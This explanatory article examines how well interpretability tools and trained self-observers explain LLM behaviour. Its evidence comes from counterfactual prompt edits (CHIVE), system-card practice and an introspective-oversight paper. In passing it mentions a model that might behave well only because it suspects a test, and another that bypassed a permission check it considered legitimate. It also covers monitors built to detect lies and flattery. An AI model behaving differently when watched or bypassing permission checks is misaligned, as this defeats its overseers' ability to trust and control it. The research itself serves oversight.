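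In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post, Marks calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. He had thought they might help when the cause was hard to guess from the transcript. In one such case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its visible reasoning mentioned the show's popularity, but when the show was moved from first place to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool could have shown that the model was attending to the show's position.

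Marks expects the tools to be most valuable when experiments on prompts are impractical. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this would require a convincing scenario in which the model could cause serious harm, which is very hard to build. CHIVE can't cover these cases because it includes only behaviours whose causes researchers can find by editing the prompt.

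Another defence of the tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen's team examined four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes, ten times per case. In every case, both models named the right cause in their first three guesses at least six times out of ten. For the Russian answers to English messages, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data in its first three guesses every time. The people who described the behaviours already knew the causes, which may have influenced their wording. The result still suggests that a tool would often be more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for producing them, and CHIVE tests that choice.

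### Beliefs, causes and system cards

Auditors often use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than what would have changed its answer. AI companies publish the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Karvonen's team cite a claim that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. They agree that detecting such a state can be valuable in itself, particularly if nobody prompted the tool to look for it. But they caution that researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

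Their main reply is that claims about belief often imply causal claims. The claim about the permission check is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check if it had not believed the bypass was legitimate. CHIVE tests claims of that kind, and the tools did not help with them.

They therefore advise treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive, and ideally testing them by changing the prompt or the activations, though they acknowledge that it is often hard to design an edit that changes only the suspected cause. They also suggest that system cards separate what a reader could learn from the transcript from what could be learned only with the tool. Most published case studies don't make this comparison, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool contributed. The comparison would be easy to add, since someone only has to read the transcript and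 write down their conclusions before using the tool.

### Training on the same experiments

The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B to answer "yes" or "no" to about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 such claims about itself. On claims from new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

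The training also helped on a task the models had not practised. They judged disputes posted on Reddit in which the user had added an opinion, then predicted whether removing the opinion would change their verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change essentially every time. Afterwards it predicted one in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The improvement was weaker on exam questions with a hint, where the trained model predicted a change in 53% of the cases where the hint made no difference, compared with 10% for Opus.

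These gains seem to come from learning general patterns in how a model behaves, which any capable observer could learn, rather than from a model examining its own internal state. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true with the roles reversed.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they misled strong models because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. A bad explanation can reduce accuracy more for a reader who already predicts well from the transcript.

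*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about self-knowledge. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own conduct. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on tests such as detecting lies and flattery, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Some of its largest gains were on flattery, where the observer has to judge whether the user's opinion changed the model's answer, much as in CHIVE. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, and the paper presents this as evidence that it helps for the observer to share weights with the model it judges.

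That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of shared weights. Both trained outsiders did far worse than the outside model that only read the transcripts, so they may have been poor monitors for other reasons. Data made with the CHIVE method also contributed little to the observer's best score, since the observer had already scored 0.904 after a first stage of training without it. A second stage used the CHIVE data to teach the observer to reason before answering. This stage raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that reasoned about the transcript (0.822).
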